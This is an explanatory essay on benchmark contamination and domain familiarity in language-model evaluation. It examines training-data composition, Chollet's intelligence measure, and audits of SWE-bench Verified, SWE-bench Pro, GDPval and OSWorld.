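# Why benchmarks drawn from well-documented domains may fail to test general intelligence

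## What a high benchmark score can and cannot show

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track their progress. Many of the best-known benchmarks for language models take their tasks from programming, office documents and popular software. The models' training data also contains a great deal of text about these subjects, so a high score can come from a general ability to solve problems, from extensive training on the subject, or from both.

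A user might ask a model for a Python program that sorts a list of numbers and get a correct one. The user then gives the model the manual for a programming language invented last week and asks for the same program. The sorting method is the same, but the model's training data included many Python sorting programs and nothing written in the new language.

A model that succeeds in Python may be using pattern retrieval, which means reusing or lightly adapting solutions from its training data, or it may be solving the problem itself. The program looks the same either way. Retrieval is a much less likely explanation for success in the invented language. The model can still recall how sorting works, but it has to learn, within one session, to correctly use a language whose rules were not in its training data. Failure in the invented language is harder to interpret, because a good human programmer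 would probably also struggle on the first day. These two tasks form a matched pair, meaning two versions of one task that differ only in how familiar the language, tool or rule is.

### How benchmarks and training work

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) describes a benchmark as a set of test inputs for which the tester already knows the desired outcome. The tester scores the system's outputs. Benchmarks appeal mainly because anyone can easily repeat the procedure on the same terms for every system.

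A model's score also depends on how the test is run. In a single-pass test, the model writes its answer once, without running or checking it. In an agentic test, it can act, see the results and revise over many steps. The software that gives the model tools, memory and feedback is called a harness, and the same model can score quite differently in two harnesses.

A model can become familiar with a kind of task at any stage of its training. It first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a training corpus, a very large collection of text and code. Post-training then makes it good at chosen kinds of work, often through reinforcement learning on graded tasks. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents these stages for a model released along with its training data. The model's main corpus holds 5.9 trillion tokens. A "midtraining" stage adds 100 billion more, including many maths problems,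 code problems and question-and-answer pairs, and a further stage on long documents comes before post-training.

### Item contamination and domain familiarity

Item contamination means that the test's own questions or answers were in the training data. Singh and Kocyigit (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, note that the idea is easy to understand but that it is surprisingly hard to say exactly which examples count as contaminated. An exact copy clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a paraphrase, a translation, or a forum post that discusses the question without giving the answer does. *LatestEval* (2023) describes a common rule that flags any test example sharing a run of 13 words or tokens with the training data. The paper adds that contamination can inflate scores, though not on every dataset, and that outsiders can hardly detect it without access to the training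 data.

The usual remedy is a private set of newly written questions, which works fairly well. But as *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (2023) points out, a tester who runs private questions through a company's online service sends them to that company. The paper recommends treating any such test as compromised if the company might use the questions for training.

Even a completely private test does not control for domain familiarity. Its questions are new, but their language, tools, formats and usual solutions were common in training, as with an unpublished Python exercise.

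*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) compares a model that has seen three school maths problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may need to reason over several steps to solve a fourth problem, while the second can solve a new one by completing a pattern, something like muscle memory. The paper discusses a narrower case than domain familiarity, in which a benchmark's published practice examples appear in the training data, but the same mechanism applies to any heavily practised type of task.

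A recent NVIDIA model shows how much legitimate practice can raise a benchmark score. Public datasets usually have a training split for practice and a test split for evaluation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes how NVIDIA used the training splits of many public datasets, but not the test splits, as seeds for synthetic questions with the same structure, difficulty and answer format. In an ablation, which compares results with and without one component, adding these questions raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Average code scores rose from 73.2 to 75.1, and maths scores barely changed.

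That procedure is clean by the usual standards, but eleven points on GPQA is a large gain from practice questions. NVIDIA says it aimed to promote transfer of capability between tasks. The model may have become better at science, better at questions that look like GPQA, or both. The ablation cannot show which, because it tests the model on the same kind of question that the practice imitated.

Developers do check for item contamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer's command line. The check looks for exact matches, near-duplicates and items with similar meanings. It is a careful check for copied questions, but the model still gets a lot of practice at command-line tasks, which was the purpose of the training.

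### What goes into a training corpus

Training data figures from the most open projects give some indication of how familiar programming and office work are to a typical model. The main corpus in *Olmo 3* is 76.1% web pages, 13.6% academic PDFs, 6.9% code from GitHub (the largest public host of software projects) and 2.6% mathematical web pages. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

The share of code varies a good deal between corpora. It was 13.8% in *Dolma* (2024), a corpus of three trillion tokens. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) lists 12.0% for SmolLM3 and 6.1% for Marin, both open models. The survey of data mixtures in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* (2025) lists 3% for Falcon and about 17% for Meta's Llama 3.

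These percentages understate the exposure. Code makes up seven per cent of the Olmo 3 corpus, or 409 billion tokens, but the team had only 137 billion tokens of distinct code, so the model was trained on each piece about three times on average. The team repeated mathematical web pages even more, using them about four and a half times on average, but kept only a little over half of its pool of ordinary web text.

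The Olmo team chose this weighting by training many tiny models on different mixtures, measuring each one on a suite of test tasks, and looking for the mixture with the best predicted average. *Olmix* (2026), a paper on data mixing that uses the same suite, lists two sets of short Python programming problems in it, HumanEval and MBPP. So the developers tuned the corpus towards benchmark tasks without needing to add any test questions to it. They knew about the risk and held back four other benchmarks as a check. They also kept question-and-answer material out of the main stage, partly because such data has an outsized effect on evaluation results.

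A few programming languages make up most of the code. The table compares two counts of educational code with a set of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) described in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* (2026). The middle column comes from *TokEval* (2026), a study of how models split text into tokens.

| Language | *Olmix*, billion tokens | *TokEval*, gigabytes | *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, share of examples |
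|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 31.3 | 11.0 | 12.3% |
| Python | 18.0 | 11.0 | 19.3% |
| C++ | 12.5 | 7.1 | 7.7% |
| JavaScript | 8.9 | 12.7 | 13.4% |
| Go | 1.4 | 3.4 | 13.3% |

The ranking of programming languages by amount of code depends on the source and the unit of measurement. Go, for example, is scarce in the educational code but plentiful among the pull requests. Python is near the top in every source, but the amounts fall steeply even among well-known languages. The *Olmix* count has over twenty times as much Java as Ruby. There is far less code in languages with small communities.

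Each of the two million pull request examples contains a project's code and a description of a problem, followed by the edits that solved it. Training on these examples covers the whole task of repairing an existing project, which is much closer to what some coding benchmarks test than training on Python code alone.

Developers also generate synthetic coding data to train models. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists roughly 588 billion tokens of synthetic material, such as invented code reviews and programming questions, and 305 billion tokens of original code from two NVIDIA code collections. The amount of code on GitHub is therefore only a rough guide to how much coding practice a model has had.

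For documents, the best public breakdown is by topic. *Olmix* counts 442 billion tokens of web data on entertainment, 310 billion on finance and business, 185 billion on education and jobs, and 170 billion on crime and law. Such data contains a great deal of business prose but probably less spreadsheet data. When the Olmo team prepared its academic PDFs, it removed documents that were more than 30% tables or more than 20% numbers. A model trained on such data may therefore be more familiar with office memos than with the spreadsheets attached to them.

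All of this evidence comes from unusually open projects, and the companies with the strongest models publish much less. Even a company that lets anyone download a model may not disclose the mix of data used to train it. *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models* reports finding no exact proportions of training data for Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 or Cohere's Aya Expanse, though Google and Alibaba give total sizes of 8 trillion and 18 trillion tokens. The open corpora are reasonable evidence that popular programming languages and business writing are common in training data, but they cannot show how much of either a particular closed model was trained on. Even less is known about post-training data.

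### Skill that money can buy

Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019), published before large language models were famous, argues that skill at a task depends heavily on prior knowledge and experience. A developer who can add either without limit can make a system as skilled as the task requires, and the result reveals little about the system's ability to generalise. In the extreme case, a lookup table containing every answer would get a perfect score.

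NVIDIA's work on law is a modest modern example. NVIDIA took a partly trained model and continued training it on a blend that included new legal datasets, among them court decisions, regulations and synthetic questions about contracts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that the model's average score on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, rose from 64.6 to 74.7. One of the new datasets has "LegalBench" in its name. The model may be very useful to a client with a contract to review, but the ten-point gain came from legal data and isn't evidence that the model improved as much in subjects in general.

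Chollet therefore proposed to measure intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs tests based on his idea, summarises this on its *ARC-AGI* page as how quickly you can learn new skills.

Simplified, his formula is:

**I = average over tasks of [ w × S × G / (P + E) ]**

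- *I* is the intelligence of the system over a chosen range of tasks.
- *w* is the value that the tester places on skill at a task.
- *S* is the level of skill reached.
- *G* is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the training examples do not already supply.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that was in the system before it began to learn the task.
- *E* is experience, the relevant information that the system took in while learning.

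The full version also averages over the courses of training that could bring a system to the required skill. It measures *G*, *P* and *E* by the length of the shortest sufficient programs, relative to the length of the full solution.

Suppose two systems reach the same skill, *S* = 1, on a task with *G* = 0.5 and *w* = 1. One needed priors (*P*) and experience (*E*) that add up to 1, so the task contributes 0.5 to its intelligence. The other needed half as much, so the task contributes 1.0. An ordinary benchmark would give both systems the same score. If the training examples already contain the whole solution, as is roughly the case in item contamination, *G* is zero and the task contributes nothing, however high the score. With domain familiarity, *G* is above zero, but *P* and *E* are large, which also lowers the contribution.

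Nobody can compute the formula exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. For a commercial model, nobody outside the company could even estimate *P* and *E* well, because so little about the data is public. The formula is more useful as advice to test designers to control what the system already knows, or at least find out what that is.

Not everyone accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that this efficiency is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet himself does not claim to have found the "one true" definition.

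### The case for measuring broad competence

The rival view puts the emphasis on what a system can do. Chollet traces it to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who described the field as the science of getting machines to do things that would require intelligence if people did them. On the modern version of this view, a system that does most kinds of valuable work well is generally intelligent, and how it came by its skills is a side issue. (A well-known summary by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Chollet also discusses, sits somewhere in between: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.)

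Much valuable work involves popular software, standard documents and common programming languages, and a benchmark made of such tasks measures performance at that work fairly directly. Employers do not pay for learning efficiency as such. Heavy exposure to these tasks is how the system qualified for the job, much as medical school qualifies a doctor. People also rely on prior knowledge.

A high benchmark score is weakest as evidence about work beyond the sampled tasks. Real jobs also involve a company's own software, recently changed procedures, and problems that nobody has written up. If a model's competence comes mostly from exposure to similar material in training, it should perform worse on those parts of the job, and a benchmark that omits them won't measure the drop. How much this matters depends on how much of the work is unlike anything in the training data, and on whether developers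 can keep adding data to fill the gaps.

The two definitions can lead people to opposite conclusions about the same machine. Semafor reported that Nvidia's chief executive had said artificial general intelligence was already here. The same item also reported that Chollet said existing benchmarks test knowledge more than reasoning, and that he presented ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, as a better test.

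### The identification problem

Statisticians speak of an identification problem when the data, however plentiful, fit several explanations equally well. Benchmark scores have one. In its simplest form:

**score = a × ability + b × exposure − difficulty**

Here *a* and *b* are the weights of the two ingredients. Suppose each weight is one half, difficulty is zero, and ability, exposure and scores all run from 0 to 100. A model with ability 60 and exposure 100 scores 80, and so does a model with ability 100 and exposure 60. Adding more tasks does not help distinguish them if each model's exposure is about the same on every task, because each model will keep getting about the same score. On a task to which neither model has been exposed, the first scores 30 and the second scores 50.

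*Olmo 3* reports that its larger base model scores 65.8 on HumanEval and 36.0 on a version that translates the problems into other programming languages. The drop looks like a result of the model's unfamiliarity with those languages, although some languages may be harder to write and the test settings may differ. In the same comparison, another model, Seed 36B, scores 71.3 and 69.2. It may be better at carrying a solution from one language to another, or it may have trained on far more code in those languages. Its makers released the model without its training data, so the scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

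*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveys results on Chollet's grid puzzles, which he designed to resist memorisation. It finds that larger models do better within each version of the test, but cannot determine whether this reflects better reasoning or contamination and tuning to the benchmark.

The equation is too simple because exposure may also create ability. A model that reads billions of lines of code might pick up habits of careful step-by-step reasoning that help it elsewhere. If so, it makes little sense to subtract exposure and call the remainder intelligence. Researchers can still test how well the skill transfers when the familiar language or tool is unavailable.

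Animal researchers have long dealt with a similar problem. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that before crediting an animal with an ability, researchers consider its previous training and familiarity with the apparatus, and try to rule out other ways it could have learned to pass. The matched pair serves a similar purpose for language models by keeping the model and the underlying task fixed while changing the exposure. No real pair is perfect, since an invented language may also be clumsier than Python, but the gap between the two scores provides information that neither score provides alone.

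Forecasters who extend a trend in familiar tasks to undocumented work, such as original research, assume that the trend comes from ability and not just exposure. Benchmarks can also mislead laboratories that set safety thresholds, the test scores at which they must add precautions. A familiar test may overstate what a model could do in an unfamiliar setting, while an unfamiliar test may understate what it could do after some practice.

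## Coding tests on famous Python projects: SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a benchmark of bugs and feature requests from twelve well-known Python projects. Scores on a smaller version, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. The projects' code, bug reports and repairs are all public, so a model's training data may cover the projects extensively and may even include the answers.

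OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how a task works. Each task starts from an issue, a GitHub report that describes a bug or requests a feature. The project's developers have already resolved the issue, so the testers can restore the repository (the project's code) to its state just before the fix. The model receives the issue text and the old code and must write a patch, a set of edits to the files. The testers then run two groups of tests. The first group fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. The second group already passes on the old code and shows whether the patch has broken anything else. The model does not receive the tests, and it gets credit only if all of them pass.

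One task comes from Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. The goal is to stop the login code from querying the database when the username is missing. The core of the developers' fix is two lines that end the login check immediately if either the username or the password is missing.

The original SWE-bench has 2,294 tasks, many with vague descriptions or unfair tests. According to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), OpenAI hired 93 developers to filter them. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified in 2024. These tasks come from twelve projects, but 231 of them (46%) come from Django alone.

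Most of the repairs are small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known repositories. *RepoMirage* (2026) cites earlier work finding that over 80% of the Verified tasks require edits to only one file. It also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 opened just one file in 53.8% of the tasks it solved. Some issues also contain the answer. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a manual check of 251 patches that an early GPT-4 system produced on the original benchmark, which found that a third of the issue descriptions included the complete solution.

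### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) cites a score of over 70% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus using tools. Progress then slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before 23 February 2026. On that date, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same.

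OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the sample, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that were not in the task description.

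One task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows the first kind of fault. The issue is a request for diagrams that use Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue. A model can write a good solution and still fail because it gave the function a different name.

OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model found difficult, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. Still, 82 tasks are 16.4% of the full 500. If a model could not legitimately pass any of them, the highest fair score would be just under 84%, not far above the 80.9% that the best model had reached. This ceiling may partly explain why the leading models' scores are closer together here than on rare programming languages.

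Faulty tests also favor models that remember the original fix: a model that remembers Pylint's will use the name `get_annotation` and pass. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a Django parameter called `edit_only`, which the task does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, about as much as the best score had gained in six months.

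To look for item contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns per task to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized. A second AI judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the astronomy package Astropy word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's label, produced the details of the issue and the corrected line of code.

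This is convincing evidence that some tasks were in the training data, but OpenAI did not publish how many were or how much the exposure raised scores.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of how many Verified tasks are contaminated. Human experts revealed each issue to a model piece by piece, without any code, and noted when it supplied correct details they had not yet shown it. Every model tested did this on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the actual patch or its tests on more than 18%. Recall of the patch or tests is strong evidence of item contamination. The 65% figure is harder to interpret because it includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows Django well could often do for an issue they had never seen.

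### Naming the faulty file without seeing the code

Liang and colleagues had already tested that ability by giving ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the name of a repository and the text of an issue, but no code or list of files. The model had to name the file that needed changing, and its answer counted only if it exactly matched a file in the real fix. The repositories in the Verified set contain 764 Python files on average, so a random guess would almost never succeed.

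The researchers repeated this on five other sets of tasks. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the scores in the paper's charts. The last column leaves out issues that contain a file path or an import statement, because these can reveal the answer.

| Set of tasks | Number of tasks | Right file, all issues | Right file, no path clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67% | 59% |
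| Other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 200 | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues from the same projects | 217 | 50% | 39% |
| Issues from seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 50% | 37% |
| RefactorBench (reorganising Python code) | 39 | 34% | 33% |
| SWE-Bench C# (projects in another language) | 75 | 25% | 12% |

The best single result was 76%, by o3 on the Verified set.

Liang and colleagues see two kinds of memorisation: memory of particular benchmark tasks and a bias towards the twelve projects in the benchmark. Their charts support the first much better than the second. The paper's text gives 50–68% for newer issues from the benchmark's projects and less than 53% for the outside projects, but the chart shows 43–59% and 46–56%. If the chart is right, the models do better on the benchmark's projects than on other famous ones only for the older issues.

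Item contamination would explain that advantage, but so would other factors. Older code has had more years to spread through tutorials, forum answers and copies of the repository, so a model could know an old version of a project well without having seen the particular issue. Developers also move and rename files, which makes a model's memory of file locations less useful for recent issues. The outside projects, which include PyTorch and pandas, may also be harder to navigate. The paper compares the sizes of some repositories, but not these.

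The careful selection of the Verified tasks probably explains little, because the models did almost as well on other tasks from the original benchmark. The two lowest rows are weak evidence either way, because RefactorBench's descriptions average 15 tokens, compared with 451 for the Verified issues, and the C# set uses a different language and different projects.

The models also named the right file 50% of the time in projects outside the benchmark, without seeing any code. Some of these answers must be easy to guess from the issue, but even without the path clues, the models were right 37% of the time. This illustrates domain familiarity, the same advantage a long-standing contributor to pandas would have over a newcomer.

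In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the real fix had changed, asked the models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file, and measured the share of five-token sequences that matched the real code. Claude 4 Opus matched 34.9% on the Verified set, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects and 13.9% on the outside projects. OpenAI's o3-mini matched only 3.6% on the Verified set, although it had named the right file 68% of the time, so a model can locate a bug without being able to reproduce the fix word for word.

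The third experiment gave the models only the lines of code just before a fix. In 31.6% of the Verified tasks, Claude 4 Opus wrote at least one edited passage exactly as the developers had, and o3-mini did so in 11.7%. The researchers ran this test only on the Verified set, so it is hard to say how many of the matches were short, predictable lines that any good programmer might have written.

None of these experiments measures how many tasks a model would fail without what it has memorized. In the actual benchmark, the model can search the repository, so it might still find the right file but take longer.

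### Disguising the projects

Chen and colleagues came closer to measuring this by pairing each repository with a disguised copy that has the same bug and tests. Their software renames the project's files, classes and functions consistently, so Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. It also rewords the issue, reorders the code within files, and rewrites the code around the bug without changing what that code does.

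All four models did worse on the disguised tasks. GPT-5.1 fell from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite had the largest drop, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the clearest signs of leaked data.

The new names caused most of the drop in scores. Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered DeepSeek's by 2.0 points and left the other two unchanged. The models also had to search much more. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one to arrive at the same patch.

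The disguise might have lowered scores on the Verified set only because unhelpful names make code harder for anyone to understand. A human programmer would also struggle if a set of database queries were called `LedgerSuite`. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 newer tasks, all created after the release of GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the disguise and 19 without it, which suggests that the new names do not in themselves make a task harder. But a loss in proportion to the one on the Verified set would have been only four or five tasks, so the check could easily have missed a real effect.

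The models kept roughly three-quarters to nine-tenths of their original scores under the disguise, so most of their performance doesn't depend on recognising a project by its names. It may still depend on long exposure to Python, its common libraries and the usual kinds of bugs, which the disguise doesn't change.

### The usual remedies

Benchmark makers usually respond to contamination with newer tasks, private code or private questions. The table shows which of the two problems each remedy addresses.

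| Remedy | Example | Removes item contamination? | Removes domain familiarity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer tasks | LiveCodeBench, SWE-rebench | Yes, for models trained before the tasks appeared | No |
| Private commercial code | Private part of SWE-bench Pro | Yes, while the code stays private | Partly: the project is new, but its language and tools usually are not |
| Private questions | AutomationBench-AA | Yes, while the questions stay private | No |

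LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems with their publication dates, so testers can use only those published after a model's training data ends. But contests reuse the same format and many of the same algorithms, and new problems of a familiar type do not necessarily stay difficult. VentureBeat reported that Artificial Analysis, which ranks language models, removed LiveCodeBench from version 4.0 of its index when it overhauled the index because tests were becoming obsolete as models improved.

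SWE-rebench does something similar with GitHub issues, and the 110 newer tasks in Chen and colleagues' check came from its March 2026 edition. GPT-5.4-mini scored 17% on those tasks and 47% on SWE-bench Verified. The whole 30-point difference can't be attributed to contamination, since the newer tasks may be harder. Disguising the Verified projects lowered the same model's score by only 11 points.

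Liang and colleagues' results show the limits of testing models on newer issues. The models' accuracy at naming a file in a repository they could not see dropped from 67% to 50% on new issues, which is still very high. A model cannot remember the answer to a new issue in an old project, but it can still use what it knows about the project. Newer tasks also stop being new once developers train the next model on more recent data.

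SWE-bench Pro draws its tasks from both public and private repositories, and they are longer and more realistic than those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI recommended it as a replacement in February 2026. The company had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks much as it had audited the earlier benchmark. An automated filter marked 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and found 200 broken ones (27.4%). Software engineers found 249 (34.1%) in a separate review. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken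 and withdrew its recommendation, five months after making it.

The faults include tests that are too strict, instructions that omit requirements or mislead the model, and tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass. Weak tests can raise a score, and the other faults mostly lower it. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and about a quarter of the benchmark has other faults. A model that failed every task in that quarter would score at most about 75%, so the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed some of them. It may have worked out the missing requirements from nearby code, guessed well, or remembered the fix, but the audit does not distinguish between these explanations.

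The rise from 23.3% to 80.3% was also measured on public tasks, so it doesn't directly show how well models work on private code. A private repository is a better test, since a model cannot have memorised its layout or past bug fixes from public data. But companies write much of their software in the same popular languages and with the same open-source libraries as public projects, so a model would still be familiar with most of the field even if it had never seen the project.

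Artificial Analysis has moved its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score, towards tests that model developers cannot see. It announced version 4.2 in September with more private test sets "to prevent gaming" (Artificial Analysis, 2026). According to a post about version 4.3, reproduced by the newsletter The Code, tests with private tasks or answers had previously made up 40% of the index and would now count for more. This definition of "private" is fairly loose, because developers can still see the questions and practise on them if only the answers are private.

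Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, which combines nine evaluations. The coding test with the most weight, FrontierCode 2.0, again consists of changes to open-source repositories. AutomationBench-AA, which counts for 5% of the index, is the clearest example of the limits of secrecy. Its 657 tasks are private, but they ask a model to carry out business procedures in simulated versions of Gmail, Google Sheets, Slack, Salesforce and other well-known products. The model has to find and use each app's programming interface, and a program then checks whether it reached the required result without breaking any rules.

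Artificial Analysis chose such tasks to bring the index closer to real-world use. Keeping them private prevents a model from memorising them, but the model has probably still read many manuals, tutorials and support threads about Gmail and Salesforce.

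## Office documents and popular software: GDPval and OSWorld

Office work raises the same problem as bug fixing in Django. Business reports, slides and spreadsheets follow conventions that a model can pick up from public examples, and popular applications have years of tutorials. Two benchmarks cover much of this work. GDPval tests whether a model can produce documents as good as a professional's, and OSWorld tests whether it can operate desktop software.

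### GDPval: documents for professionals to judge

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations that account for a large share of wages in nine big sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task is to produce something like a revenue forecast or a presentation to executives, often using reference files such as spreadsheets, slide decks, photos, audio, video and engineering designs. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

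Other professionals from the same occupation grade the work. They see the request and rank two or more unlabelled responses, one of them by a human expert. Each comparison takes over an hour. The usual score is the share of comparisons in which graders rated the model's work at least as good as the human's. The blinding is imperfect, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes. Graders agree with each other only 71% of the time.

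In the first round of results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, with 47.6%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 38.8% for GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The AI Agent Knowledge Base, a secondary source, lists 83.0% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since moved to an internal second version with longer projects. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 points higher on that version than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

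The graders consider structure, style and appearance as well as correctness, and presentation seems to matter a lot. Claude Opus 4.1 won the first round and was particularly good at formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5's strengths were following instructions and calculating correctly. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 a long prompt with advice on fonts, charts and file types, and a routine for inspecting every page as an image before submission, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. The prompt contained nothing about law or nursing, so the gain must have come from better presentation and more careful checking.

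In another experiment, GDPval cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on the shortened prompts. A model can learn from public documents what a sales report normally looks like, but not where a particular company keeps its sales figures.

### OSWorld: operating a desktop computer

*OSWorld* has 369 tasks, or 361 without the eight that need Google Drive. The model gets an instruction and a virtual computer running Ubuntu, a version of Linux. It sees the screen through screenshots and acts with the mouse and keyboard. The software includes the LibreOffice office suite, the Chrome browser, the image editor GIMP and the code editor VS Code. One task is to duplicate the last two slides of a presentation. When the model stops, a script checks whether the computer is in the required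 final state, however the model got there.

The best model scored 12.24% in the original OSWorld tests, compared with 72.36% for people. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results for a corrected version of the benchmark. On 7 August 2026, the best agent's score was 90.2%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without any special channel for running code or reading the structure of the interface.

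Epoch AI's 2025 review of OSWorld notes that the human testers were college students, so their score doesn't measure what an experienced office worker could do. Epoch AI expects that many of the students' slowest tasks involved learning unfamiliar programs such as GIMP. A model trained on GIMP tutorials has an advantage over a student who has never opened the program.

### OSWorld 2.0: partial and full scores

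*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the same group, XLANG Lab, replaces these short exercises with 108 workflows. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original. The software ranges from LibreOffice and Slack to specialist programs such as FreeCAD, for engineering design, and MuseScore, for sheet music. The group also built 31 websites for the tasks, including ones for email, banking and team chat.

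In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, collects receipts from email and charges from a bank account, and finds missing employee details in an old report. A new email arrives while it is working and changes what it has to do.

A script, sometimes with a model acting as judge, grades each task against about 27 checkpoints. This produces two scores. According to Epoch AI, binary accuracy is the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints passed. The two scores can differ widely. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, its partial score would be about 95%, but its binary accuracy would be only about 25%.

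In the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finishing 20.6% of the tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% compared with 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% compared with 18.2%).

TechRadar reported much higher scores when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September: 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are probably partial scores. They may also cover only some of the tasks, since IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI ran its speed comparison on an offline subset of the benchmark. Comparing 72.6% with the earlier 20.6% would therefore exaggerate progress, although a rise from 54.8% would still be substantial.

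Claude Opus 4.8's drop from 83.5% on the original OSWorld to 20.6% on the new tasks does not by itself show that the high score depended on familiar tasks, because the new tasks are also far longer and are scored much more strictly, with every checkpoint required to pass. XLANG Lab found that the agents mostly failed by losing track of constraints, missing new messages and not checking their work. In a comparison by task length, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20–24% of the tasks shorter than 45 minutes, but no model finished any of the tasks longer than 163 minutes.

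Familiarity may still explain some of the drop. XLANG Lab observes that people rarely publish complete professional workflows, which often contain private data, and that public material is mostly introductory tutorials and isolated problems. The original OSWorld tasks look a lot like that material, unlike the task of filing a claim across an email account, a bank and an old reimbursement website.

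### How models become familiar with office work

The writers of these tests rely on the same public material that models can learn from. Epoch AI reports that some of the original OSWorld tasks came from forums and tutorials. For OSWorld 2.0, the annotators who produced about 90% of the tasks first learned the software from YouTube tutorials and official documentation, then looked for ideas in Reddit discussions, more online tutorials and their own work. A model trained on such material has learned from much the same sources as the person who wrote the task, even if the exact task was not in its training data.

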